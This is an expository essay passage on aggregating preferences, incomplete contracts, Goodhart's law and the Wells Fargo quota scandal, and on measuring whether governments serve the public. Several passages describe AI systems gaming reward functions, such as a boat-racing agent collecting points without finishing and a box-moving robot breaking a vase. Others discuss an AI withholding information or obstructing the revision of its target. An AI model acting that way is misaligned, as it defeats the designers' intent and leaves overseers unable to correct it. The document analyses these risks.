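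In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow listed conditions that a good procedure might have to meet and asked which procedures met them all. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets all of these conditions:

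- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

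Arrow also assumed that the procedure uses only people's rankings, with no information about how strongly they feel. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Every way of avoiding the theorem's conclusion drops either one of its conditions or the restriction to rankings.

| Way out | What it gives up | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting on questions where preferences line up | Unrestricted domain | It can fail when they don't line up |
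| A partial ordering | Social ordering | Many pairs stay unranked |
| A fixed ranking, for example from a sacred text | Weak Pareto | It can overrule everybody |
| Rule by one person | Non-dictatorship | Other people's wishes may count for nothing |
| Points for each place in a voter's ranking | Independence | A third option can change the result |
| The sum, the product or maximin | The restriction to rankings | Somebody has to measure and compare people's welfare |

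The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles when the options lie along a scale, such as low, medium and high spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With three options, this condition means that nobody ranks the middle one last. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that no arrangement of the options in Condorcet's example meets this condition. In the town's vote, the clinic, the library and the park each come last for somebody, so none of them can be the middle option.

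A points system such as the Borda count violates independence. Suppose each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three voters rank the options clinic, library, park, and two rank them library, park, clinic. The library wins by 7 points to the clinic's 6. If the last two voters move the park to the bottom of their lists, the clinic wins by 8 to 7, even though no voter has changed which of those two they prefer. Voters who understand this can help their favorite by ranking an option they don't want above its main rival.

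Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure for combining people's rankings works for every possible set of rankings. The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, but this goes too far, because many real disputes are easier to resolve than the worst case. Comparing welfare between people is also more feasible than Arrow suggested. An emergency nurse treats a severed artery before a splinter without needing to feel either patient's pain. But Riker was right that the result of a vote can depend on the order of the ballots as well as on what voters want, so the winner should be modest about claiming to speak for the people.

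### The reasons behind a ranking

Arrow's theorem is about combining rankings, but Edelman and colleagues object to the rankings themselves because they leave out people's reasons for their preferences. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or under pressure from relatives, and the ranking is the same in both cases. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, or by correcting preferences for known biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which conditions to exclude already requires a view about what is good for people, which can't be derived from the ranking.

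Rankings also turn moral arguments into differences of taste. If one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, a ranking records the disagreement but not their reasons, such as the search for truth or the protection of human dignity, so the groups have nothing to discuss. Similarly, a model that contains only preferences represents a society's rejection of slavery as a change of taste rather than as progress.

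Writing values down in plain language preserves more, and AI developers now do this in documents that set out how their models should behave. Edelman and colleagues argue that this language leaves too much open to interpretation. Suppose an AI system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could follow the instruction by supplying the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the concepts and leaving the student to write the answers. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may lead the system to refuse all medical questions. When members of the public write the principles, some contribute political slogans, which may express a considered position or just loyalty to a side.

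Edelman and colleagues propose **thick models of value**, structured descriptions that record the reasons and social meaning behind people's values as well as how people rank options. They compare the structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but not what a speaker can choose to say. They describe four ways to build such a model, which can be combined. The first is to restrict what a value can be about, for instance by excluding anything people want only as a means, such as money. The second is to accept a norm only if a community actually practises it. The third is to test whether a value remains useful from many standpoints, or whether people could justify a norm to each other. The fourth is to check whether a new value improves on an old one, for example by correcting an oversight. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect, which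 helps explain when each should come first.

In practice, when a user says they want to be healthy, an AI assistant would find out whether they care about living a long life or enjoying movement. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* extends the idea to firms, with the example of a hypothetical gym that earns money when its members stay fit instead of when they pay their fees. Such models might also reduce how much information is lost as people's wishes pass through companies and markets.

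The case against rankings is stronger than the case for thick models, which Edelman and colleagues concede are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The grammar is also less neutral than the comparison suggests. A family that has gone hungry may regard building up savings as part of living well, and a model that classes money only as a means would leave that out. Even a detailed account of why villagers value quiet and commuters value time with their children doesn't settle how much quiet to trade for how much time, so a government choosing between a motorway and a railway still has to weigh them.

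### The moral graph experiment

Klingefjord and colleagues built one of the few working examples and tried it on 500 Americans, selected to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the first run, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on January 6.

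A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. If the participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about a difficult choice in their own life and what they had paid attention to at the time. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could correct. The researchers report that 97% of participants completed a card. The system merged cards that expressed the same value.

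Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, such as from instilling discipline in a child to igniting the child's curiosity. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers found the winning values using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to an arrow if it comes from a value that other arrows point to.

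This method can bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. The researchers found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank results as more people took part but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

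In a follow-up survey, participants saw their own value between two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. Edelman and colleagues report this more broadly, as 89% calling both the process and the output fair, even when their own value did not win. Participants did not judge the whole graph, or a chatbot trained on it, since none yet existed. In answer to a separate question, 89.1% said that the process represented them well. The method also scored higher on measures of legitimacy than two consultations that the researchers ran on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's comments.

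GPT-4's role makes these results harder to interpret. The researchers had it write each story so that the change of values looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they accept that a convincing story might sway participants. One published interview also shows how the process can hide disagreement. A participant who had called abortion murder was offered a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her the card would not guide its conversations with all users, although the study was collecting values for a shared model. She then accepted the card, but "only with fellow Christians".

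People can also agree more easily on how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl than on whether abortion should be legal. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that some conflicts are about power, with a winner and a loser, and that their process cannot resolve these. They tested it only on Americans acting in good faith. The study gives some reason to think that people on opposite sides share more values than their slogans suggest, but it helps little in deciding how to divide a budget between them.

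### Society's interest as the result of a fair process

Some people conclude that society's interest is whatever a fair and contestable process decides. The process might be an election, a court case or a citizens' assembly. On this procedural view, the town with three voters has no hidden true ranking of the clinic, the library and the park. If everyone had an equal say, nobody rigged the order of the votes and the losers can reopen the question later, then the winning option is the one that serves the town. This view doesn't need a common scale of welfare or an expert on other people's values. Arrow's result is also less of a problem for it, because it never assumed that a social ranking existed before the vote.

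The main objection is that a fair process can get things wrong. Suppose the people who drink from the arsenic well debate openly and vote against testing the water, because they all believe it is clean. If their interest is whatever the vote settled, then drinking arsenic is in their interest. A defender can reply that the decision is contestable, so a doctor who discovers the poison can ask for a second vote. But the doctor would ask because the water is making people ill, which was true before anybody voted. Contesting a decision makes sense only if there is a right answer independent of the process.

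The process also leaves out some people, such as children not yet born and foreigners who live downstream. Even if it is fair to voters, the result may not be good for these people.

A more modest version of the view avoids these problems. A fair process can give an institution the authority to act where people disagree, without defining what is good for them. A vote could entitle the government to choose either the buses or the railway, but it could not make the late railway better for anyone than the one that arrives on time.

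## Why mandates, incentives and targets fall short of what they stand for

Once a country has voted for a railway, the government has to tell a company what to do. It can write a contract, set targets and pay bonuses for meeting them. These all stand in for what passengers and villagers want, but each leaves something out, so a company that follows its instructions exactly may still serve the country badly.

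### The cases nobody wrote down

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each party must do and will receive in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people can rarely write one. In its example, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The parties never meant to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but they left out these exceptions.

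Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee every situation, and it costs money to think through and write down the ones they can. If the right way to run a train depended on just 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is snow on the line, a complete contract would have to cover more than a million combinations. Some clauses would be useless because no court could check the facts. A party may also leave out a clause to hide what it knows. For example, a company that knows a bridge is weak might not suggest a clause about bridges, since this would reveal the problem and worsen the deal it could get.

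Laws and charters have the same gaps. A 1950 charter that required a library to lend books to residents did not settle whether it should later lend laptops. Leaving a gap can be sensible if the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide.

Until then, somebody has to decide the cases the contract doesn't list, and often it is the owner. If the railway contract has no clause about bicycles, whoever owns the carriages decides whether to allow them. According to a core result in economics, summarised by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect joint profit. That is good advice for the two parties, but it gives no weight to villagers who live beside the track.

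Courts and custom fill other gaps by adding implied terms, obligations that everybody takes for granted. Information also affects who decides. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A minister may have the right to overrule the railway company on which bridges to close, but if only the company's engineers know the state of the bridges, the company effectively decides. If the minister learns enough to overrule the engineers, they have less reason to investigate, because the minister may ignore their advice.

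### Incomplete rewards for AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this analysis to an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. Designers cannot foresee every situation either, and they do not know how to express some goals as a reward. When OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, the system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable.

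Designers have more say over a system's goals than employers have over their employees' goals. But if designers set a reward that differs from what they want, the system's pursuit of that reward can conflict with their wishes, much as an employee's interests can conflict with an employer's.

Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. She walks around it, even though her contract has no clause about vases. She knows that breaking it would be wrong, and that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A rule against breaking things would not always help, because breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest building AI that can work out what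 a community's norms require in a given case, instead of giving it a fixed list of norms.

Language models trained on large amounts of human writing have since made part of this easier, because they can usually predict that people would want the vase left standing. But the worker also has something to lose if she ignores the norm. A system may identify the norm and still break it if its training rewarded only the number of boxes. Managers can be in a similar position when they know what their customers need but their bonuses depend on something else.

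### Goodhart's law and unmeasured work

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In LaCroix's terms, this is misalignment on the objectives axis.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and all four can affect a government that judges railway lines by how many trains arrive on time:

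- **Luck:** the line with the best figures this month may only have had the best weather.
- **Extremes:** punctuality usually goes with good service, but a company can add so much spare time to the timetable that no train is ever late and every journey is slow.
- **Mistaken causes:** good track makes trains punctual, but a manager who gets trains in on time by skipping village stops has not improved the track.
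- **Gaming:** staff can cancel a late train so that it does not count as late.

Strong rewards can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, argue that many jobs combine several tasks, so a reward for one task can draw effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this problem to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their staff respond strongly to bonuses.

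Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between test drill and problem-solving, and the benefit to pupils equals the hours of drill multiplied by the hours of problem-solving. The school pays a bonus for test scores, which is worth *b* points to the teacher for each hour of drill. A teacher who maximises the pupils' benefit plus the bonus will spend 5 + *b*/2 hours on drill, up to the full ten.

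| Bonus per hour of drill | Hours of drill | Hours of problem-solving | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The largest bonus would seem to work best if judged only by test scores. But a small bonus can be worth paying if it makes people work harder overall. If a bonus of 4 led the teacher to work 12 hours instead of 10, the teacher would spend 8 on drill and 4 on problem-solving, and the pupils' benefit would rise to 32. The model therefore implies that incentives should be weaker where important work goes unmeasured, but not that a fixed salary is always best.

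In a related example from George Baker and colleagues, a garage pays its mechanics for each repair they complete. The garage can easily count repairs but cannot easily tell whether a car needed them, so the mechanics have a reason to mislead customers.

### The Wells Fargo sales quotas

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, said it wanted to sell existing customers additional products they needed. It measured success by the number of accounts and products per household, which it called the cross-sell metric and reported to investors. The Department of Justice's February 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank includes a statement of facts that the bank accepted as true.

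The leaders of the bank's main retail division raised sales goals nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, people in various parts of the division thought the goals were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted or would use. Many employees believed they would be disciplined or fired if they fell short. Thousands of them responded by opening accounts without permission or selling products they knew were of little or no use to the customer.

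People at the bank called this "gaming". Employees also gamed the conditions that the bank attached to a sale. They got credit for some new accounts only if the accounts contained money, so they moved money in from the customer's existing accounts. They got credit for a bill-payment service only after the customer had made a payment, so they encouraged customers to make token payments.

In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, announced that it had fined Wells Fargo $100 million. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*, the bank's own analysis found roughly 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. These figures count suspected cases rather than proven fraud. The bank also had to pay $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to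 Los Angeles.

The CFPB's 2016 consent order reported about $2 million in fees on roughly 85,000 suspect deposit accounts, or about $24 each. In 2020, the bank admitted that it had also damaged some customers' credit ratings and misused their personal information, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. The SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020) reports that $500 million of the $3 billion settlement was for investors, whom the bank had misled about the success of its strategy.

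Goodhart's law explains only part of this case, because senior people knew about the problem for years. An internal investigations manager called it a "growing plague" in 2004. In 2012 a risk officer asked why the division's head was preparing a sales plan they knew was unattainable, and a colleague blamed pressure from the cross-sell metric, which also affected some executives' pay. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed over 5,300 employees for sales ethics violations. Almost all who were dismissed or resigned worked in branches.

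The metric was also a poor guide for investors. It rose by 0.11 products per household in 2013, and the bank reported a record. But 0.04 of the rise came from counting a type of product the bank had previously left out, and the rest came from products that had been inactive for at least a year. Executives later developed a measure of "active" products and found that up to 10% of the accounts had gone unused in the previous 12 months. They never published the measure, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

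### From connection to quarterly revenue

Wells Fargo's staff had to break rules to raise their figures, but an institution can also fail to meet its goal when everyone follows the rules. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a social network. Suppose Nadia joins one to stay close to her sister, who lives abroad.

The recommender system records Nadia's engagement, such as her clicks and the minutes she spends, but not why she stayed. Half an hour catching up with her sister can look the same as half an hour arguing with a stranger.

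The company then counts daily active users. Nadia adds one to the total whether she talks to her sister all evening or opens the app for ten seconds out of habit. The total doesn't show how much she used the network or what she did there.

Investors look at quarterly revenue, which reflects what advertisers and others paid the company. It doesn't measure whether Nadia feels closer to her sister. If she slowly stops trusting the network but keeps using it for another two years, this quarter's revenue may not change.

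Investors who want more revenue then push the company to find more daily users, and the company in turn asks its engineers to increase engagement. Nadia may end up seeing more arguments even though nobody wanted her to. Edelman and colleagues note that real institutions are less neatly layered than this, and that some managers do ask users what they think. The company may lose out too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that maximising clicks in the short term can reduce engagement in the long term.

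A proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, can also dominate public debate. Edelman and colleagues give the example of schools, where political pressure to raise test scores limits the options that parents and voters consider. People then argue about how to raise scores, and nobody proposes a shared goal such as educating creative or well-rounded citizens. But institutions still need summary figures, because an investor with shares in fifty companies can't interview all their users and a minister can't visit every classroom.

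### When the means grow

A target can serve people well while an institution is small and harm them once the institution becomes more powerful. Suppose the railway company's target is to run as many freight trains as it can, and it runs *x* a day. Each train is worth one point to the country. The harm to the villages from noise and closed level crossings is *x*²/20 points, because people barely notice a few trains but can hardly cross the line when there are thirty. Society's net benefit is therefore *x* − *x*²/20.

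| Trains the company can run | Value of the freight | Harm to the villages | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | **5** |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | −15 |

The company always runs as many trains as it can. As its capacity grows from 5 trains to 10, its score on the target and the net benefit both rise, so the target looks like a good one. Beyond 10, each extra train does more harm than good, and at 30 the country would be better off with no freight trains. The target fails because the company's capacity has grown, while the target and the company's motives have stayed the same. Similarly, a target that worked when an institution depended on human staff may fail once AI lets it do far more.

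Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related theorem about an agent that maximises an incomplete target. They make the following assumptions:

- People care about several features of the world and always prefer more of each, other things being equal.
- The agent's target stays fixed and omits at least one of these features. It rises whenever any feature it includes rises.
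- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one feature only by reducing another.
- The agent keeps going until the target is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.
- For any level of welfare, the possible states of the world that reach it form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
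- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

Under these assumptions, the agent eventually pushes welfare below any given level, as long as the omitted feature can fall far enough. Among the states that keep welfare at or above that level, one scores highest on the target. From that state, the agent can still raise the target by taking a little more from the omitted feature and using the freed resources to raise a feature that counts toward the target. The agent therefore moves on to states with higher scores, all of which fall below the given level of welfare.

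Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The target includes only revenue and engagement quality. Overall welfare rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Targeting any other two of the four features also eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

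The theorem does not show how soon the harm begins, and a real institution may run out of money or staff long before then. It also assumes that only limited resources constrain the agent. A legal cap on night-time noise in the villages, for example, would limit how much the railway company could disturb residents' sleep. But the theorem undermines the common assumption that an institution that is useful now will become more useful as it gets better at meeting its targets.

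### What the remedies cost

One remedy, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is to weaken the incentive. Wells Fargo's retail division abolished product sales goals for its employees in 2016. But managers then lose a simple way to tell who is working well. A teacher on a fixed salary can neglect both drill and problem-solving, and the head teacher may have to sit in on lessons to find out.

Adding measures makes it harder to succeed by neglecting everything else. But people can manipulate a second measure to protect the first, as some Wells Fargo employees did when they changed customers' contact details so that the bank's satisfaction surveys wouldn't reach them. The theorem also applies to a target with any number of measures if the target omits something people care about. Someone also has to decide how much each measure counts, as in ratings and indices. A company with twelve measures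 can nearly always point to one that improved, which makes it harder to hold the company to account for the others.

A law or a company charter can instead impose a broad duty, such as treating customers fairly, and leave people to judge what it requires. Such a duty covers faked deposits even if no lawmaker imagined them. However, a company may not know in advance what the duty requires, and its customers may need years in court to prove a breach. The duty also gives power to whoever interprets it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that people are willing to sign incomplete contracts because they expect a neutral process to fill the gaps. A broad duty therefore does little if the company can influence the judge. Managers may also follow a precise target instead of a broad principle. Wells Fargo publicly promised to start with customers' needs, but its managers judged employees on sales.

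The power to revise a target is the most promising of these remedies, because no one has to get the target right at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement, but only under certain conditions. At each revision, the target must include the features that currently matter most for the resources they use. The agent must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or obstruct the revision. If the agent might waste resources without limit, only switching it off immediately is sure to avoid harm.

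Leaders of Wells Fargo's retail division began to learn in 2002 that employees were gaming the sales goals, but the goals lasted until 2016. In 2015 some of these leaders gave a regulator information that played down the pressure on staff. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an AI system might likewise withhold information to keep its current reward. An institution's principals therefore need their own sources of information to revise its targets in time.

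Revising targets also weakens accountability. If the government changes the railway company's targets every year, the company can blame poor results on the changes, and a minister can drop a target just before the country misses it. A binding contract makes targets harder to change, but the government may have to pay for every revision. For example, a company with a signed timetable can demand a high price for adding a village stop.

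Another approach is to limit what an institution can affect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain on a target is also a gain for people if the target values the features it includes as people do and the agent leaves every omitted feature unchanged. But it is hard to know what the agent must leave alone, because the designers never thought of many of the features they omitted.

A cruder way is to limit the institution's size. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years*, 2026). It removed the cap in 2025 and ended the enforcement action in March 2026, after the bank improved its governance and risk management and outside reviewers checked the changes (Federal Reserve, 2026). A cap on size is easy to check and doesn't require a perfect definition of good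 banking, but it limits useful lending as well as harmful sales.

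## How alignment with public interests can be measured

Nobody can check a whole government the way outside reviewers could check Wells Fargo's reforms, because there is no agreed list of reforms that would make a government serve its people. Researchers have instead compared policy with opinion polls, asked experts to score countries, and rated companies on what they disclose, but some of the best-known results are much weaker than they look.

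### Whose wishes American policy follows

The best-known study of this kind is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. His team then checked news reports and government records to see whether the change happened within four years. In 2014, he and Page added the positions of 43 interest groups and compared their influence with that of median earners (the 50th percentile) and the affluent (the 90th).

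The aim was to measure responsiveness, or how much a government's actions change when its people's wishes change. Each number below is an estimate of how strongly a group's support for a policy change was associated with the government making that change.

| | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Median earners | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

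When Gilens and Page held other groups' views fixed, the estimated effect of median earners' views on policy fell almost to zero. They estimated that about 30% of proposed changes went through whether few or most median earners wanted them. By contrast, 18% went through when a fifth of the affluent were in favour, and 45% when four-fifths were. Tested alone, median earners' views seem to matter nearly as much as those of the affluent, but this might only be because the two groups usually want the same things.

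Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. Several news outlets went further and called the United States an oligarchy, a claim Gilens and Page did not make, as Bashir (2015) points out.

### Why agreement is not yet influence

Median earners and the affluent took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 policy questions. A government that always did what the affluent wanted would therefore side with median earners about 90% of the time, even if it ignored them. Earlier studies had found that American policy matched majority opinion about two-thirds of the time, but that match alone doesn't establish whose preferences shaped the policy.

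A group's influence depends on what would have happened if its members had wanted something else. To tell whether median earners influenced a tax cut they supported, researchers would need to know whether Congress would still have passed it if those earners had opposed it. They can't rerun the vote, so they have to separate the influence of different groups statistically, which is hard when the groups' views are correlated.

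Bashir tested Gilens and Page's method on artificial data with the same correlations as the real data, setting how much influence median earners had. When he gave them slightly more than half as much influence as the affluent, the method's estimate of their influence was still essentially zero in over 20% of trials. When he gave them as much influence as interest groups, the estimate was essentially zero in over 10%. Gilens and Page's near-zero result for median earners could therefore be partly due to chance.

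He also counted the outcomes when the two groups were on opposite sides, and found that median earners got their way 47% of the time. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien also found only a small advantage for the affluent when they analysed Gilens's data in 2017.

But a 47% win rate isn't good evidence of influence either. Someone who calls a coin toss wins half the time without affecting the coin. Median earners were also more likely to oppose change, and the American system changes slowly. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened less than half the time. Some of the median earners' wins may only reflect this inertia.

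Peter Enns, another political scientist, argued in 2015 that median earners have little reason to revolt, because policy usually ends up about where they want it. Suppose 75% of median earners and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 55% of median earners and 40% of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 15 points on both questions, but school funding has more support in each group, so a government that followed either one would fund the schools first.

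Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, objected that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. If median earners had done as well as the affluent in those cases, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different, or 1.1% of all proposals. But this count gives every policy equal weight, and one of the twenty could be a major tax reform. People who get what they want only because powerful people agree with them also have no protection once that agreement ends.

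### A paradox in the data

In earlier work, Gilens used a simpler test that included only policies where support differed by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. He found that policy reflected the preferences of the affluent but not those of the poor (the 10th percentile). In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) argues that selecting policies this way can produce such a result by itself. The invented figures below illustrate how this can happen, using four equally common types of policy.

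| Type of policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the affluent are keener | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B: the affluent are keener | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C: the poor are keener | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D: the poor are keener | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Among these policies, support among the poor rises by 20 points from A to B, and again from C to D, and adoption rises by 10 points each time. Combining the two pairs hides this, because policies that the affluent like more than the poor do are adopted more often at the same level of support among the poor. If we sort all the policies by support among the poor, the share adopted is 30% at every level, because B and C average 30%. If we sort them by support among the affluent, the share climbs from 20% to 30% to 40%, so the government seems to follow the affluent and ignore the poor. A trend that appears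 within each part of the data but disappears or reverses when the parts are combined is called Simpson's paradox.

In Gilens's real data, the estimated responsiveness was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns adjusted for the head start, the estimates were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

The invented figures fit equally well with a government that gives the poor as much weight as the affluent and with one that ignores the poor completely. The second explanation fits because the share adopted in every row is half the support among the affluent plus five points. Enns found a similar problem when he simulated realistic data. His corrected method gave similar positive estimates for both groups whether policy responded to both, only to the affluent or only to the poor. He also found that Gilens and Page's joint test depends heavily on an estimate of polling error,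 and the true error is unknown. He concludes that Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds to the poor and median earners or ignores them.

The data also contain little information about the very rich. In 2022, a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires held much of the influence they had found, but they could not test this with their polls.

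Enns suggests treating the public as a single group, whose views can be distinguished from those of interest groups. Measured this way, policy responds to the public about as strongly as to business groups. This is some evidence against the bleakest reading of Gilens and Page, but the "public" here includes the affluent, so the result doesn't show whose wishes within the public matter.

Similar studies of Norway and the Netherlands found that policy followed the preferences of the affluent much more closely than those of the poor, even though both countries are more equal than the United States. But these studies also selected policies on which the groups' support differed, so Enns's objection applies to them too. Research on Spain, and a joint study of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, used the size of the gap in support between the groups to predict policy. Enns shows that some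 versions of this method force the estimates for the two groups to be equal and opposite, so if policy responds to one group, it appears to go against the other's preferences.

A few studies avoid polls. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington, for example, compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They did not find that poorer people were less well represented. Other researchers find that how well each income group is represented varies with the party in power and the type of policy, and that policy sometimes follows the preferences of middle- or low-income people most closely.

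### Expert scores for countries

Researchers often rely on experts to judge whether a government rigs elections or jails journalists, because polls don't show this. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, aims to have at least five experts answer each question about a country, such as how far its government censors the press. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem also asks them to rate invented countries and uses their answers in a statistical model that adjusts for strictness.

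V-Dem's index of electoral democracy combines five scores between 0 and 1, for elected officials, the right to vote, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of these scores, and the other half is their product. Suppose a country scores 0 on clean elections, which have a weight of a quarter, and 1 on everything else. The weighted average is 0.75 and the product is 0, so the index is 0.375. Including the product keeps a government from fully making up for stolen elections with a free press.

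The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine existing surveys and expert assessments into six scores, including control of corruption and the rule of law. A source gets more weight if it agrees with the others. This makes sense if the sources are independent, but two risk analysts may agree just because they read the same newspaper. For most of the indicators' history, the compilers also set the world average at zero every year, so a decline that affected every country equally would not have shown up in the scores.

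Expert judgement has become controversial because much of the evidence that democracy is in decline depends on it. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps from reading so much about democratic decline. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem replied that they found little evidence of such a shift. They also argued that objective signs can miss subtle damage. For example, a ruling party that takes over the television stations may still hold elections on time and even lose one.

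Neither objective counts nor expert scores are enough alone. Counts are easier to check, but somebody has to choose what to count, and an ambitious ruler can avoid doing the things that are counted. Expert scores can include less visible abuses, but it is hard to prove that a score of 6 today means the same thing as a 6 in 2005.

A headline figure based on population can also depend on how researchers classify one large country. According to V-Dem's 2025 report, 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies. India has about 18% of the world's people, and V-Dem classes it as an autocracy that holds elections. If V-Dem classed India as a democracy instead, the figure would fall to about 54%.

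Most of these scores measure how a government gains and uses power, so they help show whether people can correct it. They measure less directly whether its decisions serve people well, since a country with clean elections can still have unsafe drinking water.

### Ratings that disagree about the same firm

Investors who care about a company's effects on society often use sustainability ratings, which cover matters such as pollution and the treatment of workers. The economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings of the same firms. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings, which assess whether a firm will repay its debts, have correlations above 0.9 between agencies.

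They traced the disagreement to three sources:

- **Scope (38%):** one agency counts a firm's political lobbying and another leaves it out.
- **Measurement (56%):** both agencies rate the treatment of workers, but one uses staff turnover and the other uses court cases.
- **Weights (6%):** both agencies have the same information but differ on how much lobbying matters compared with pollution.

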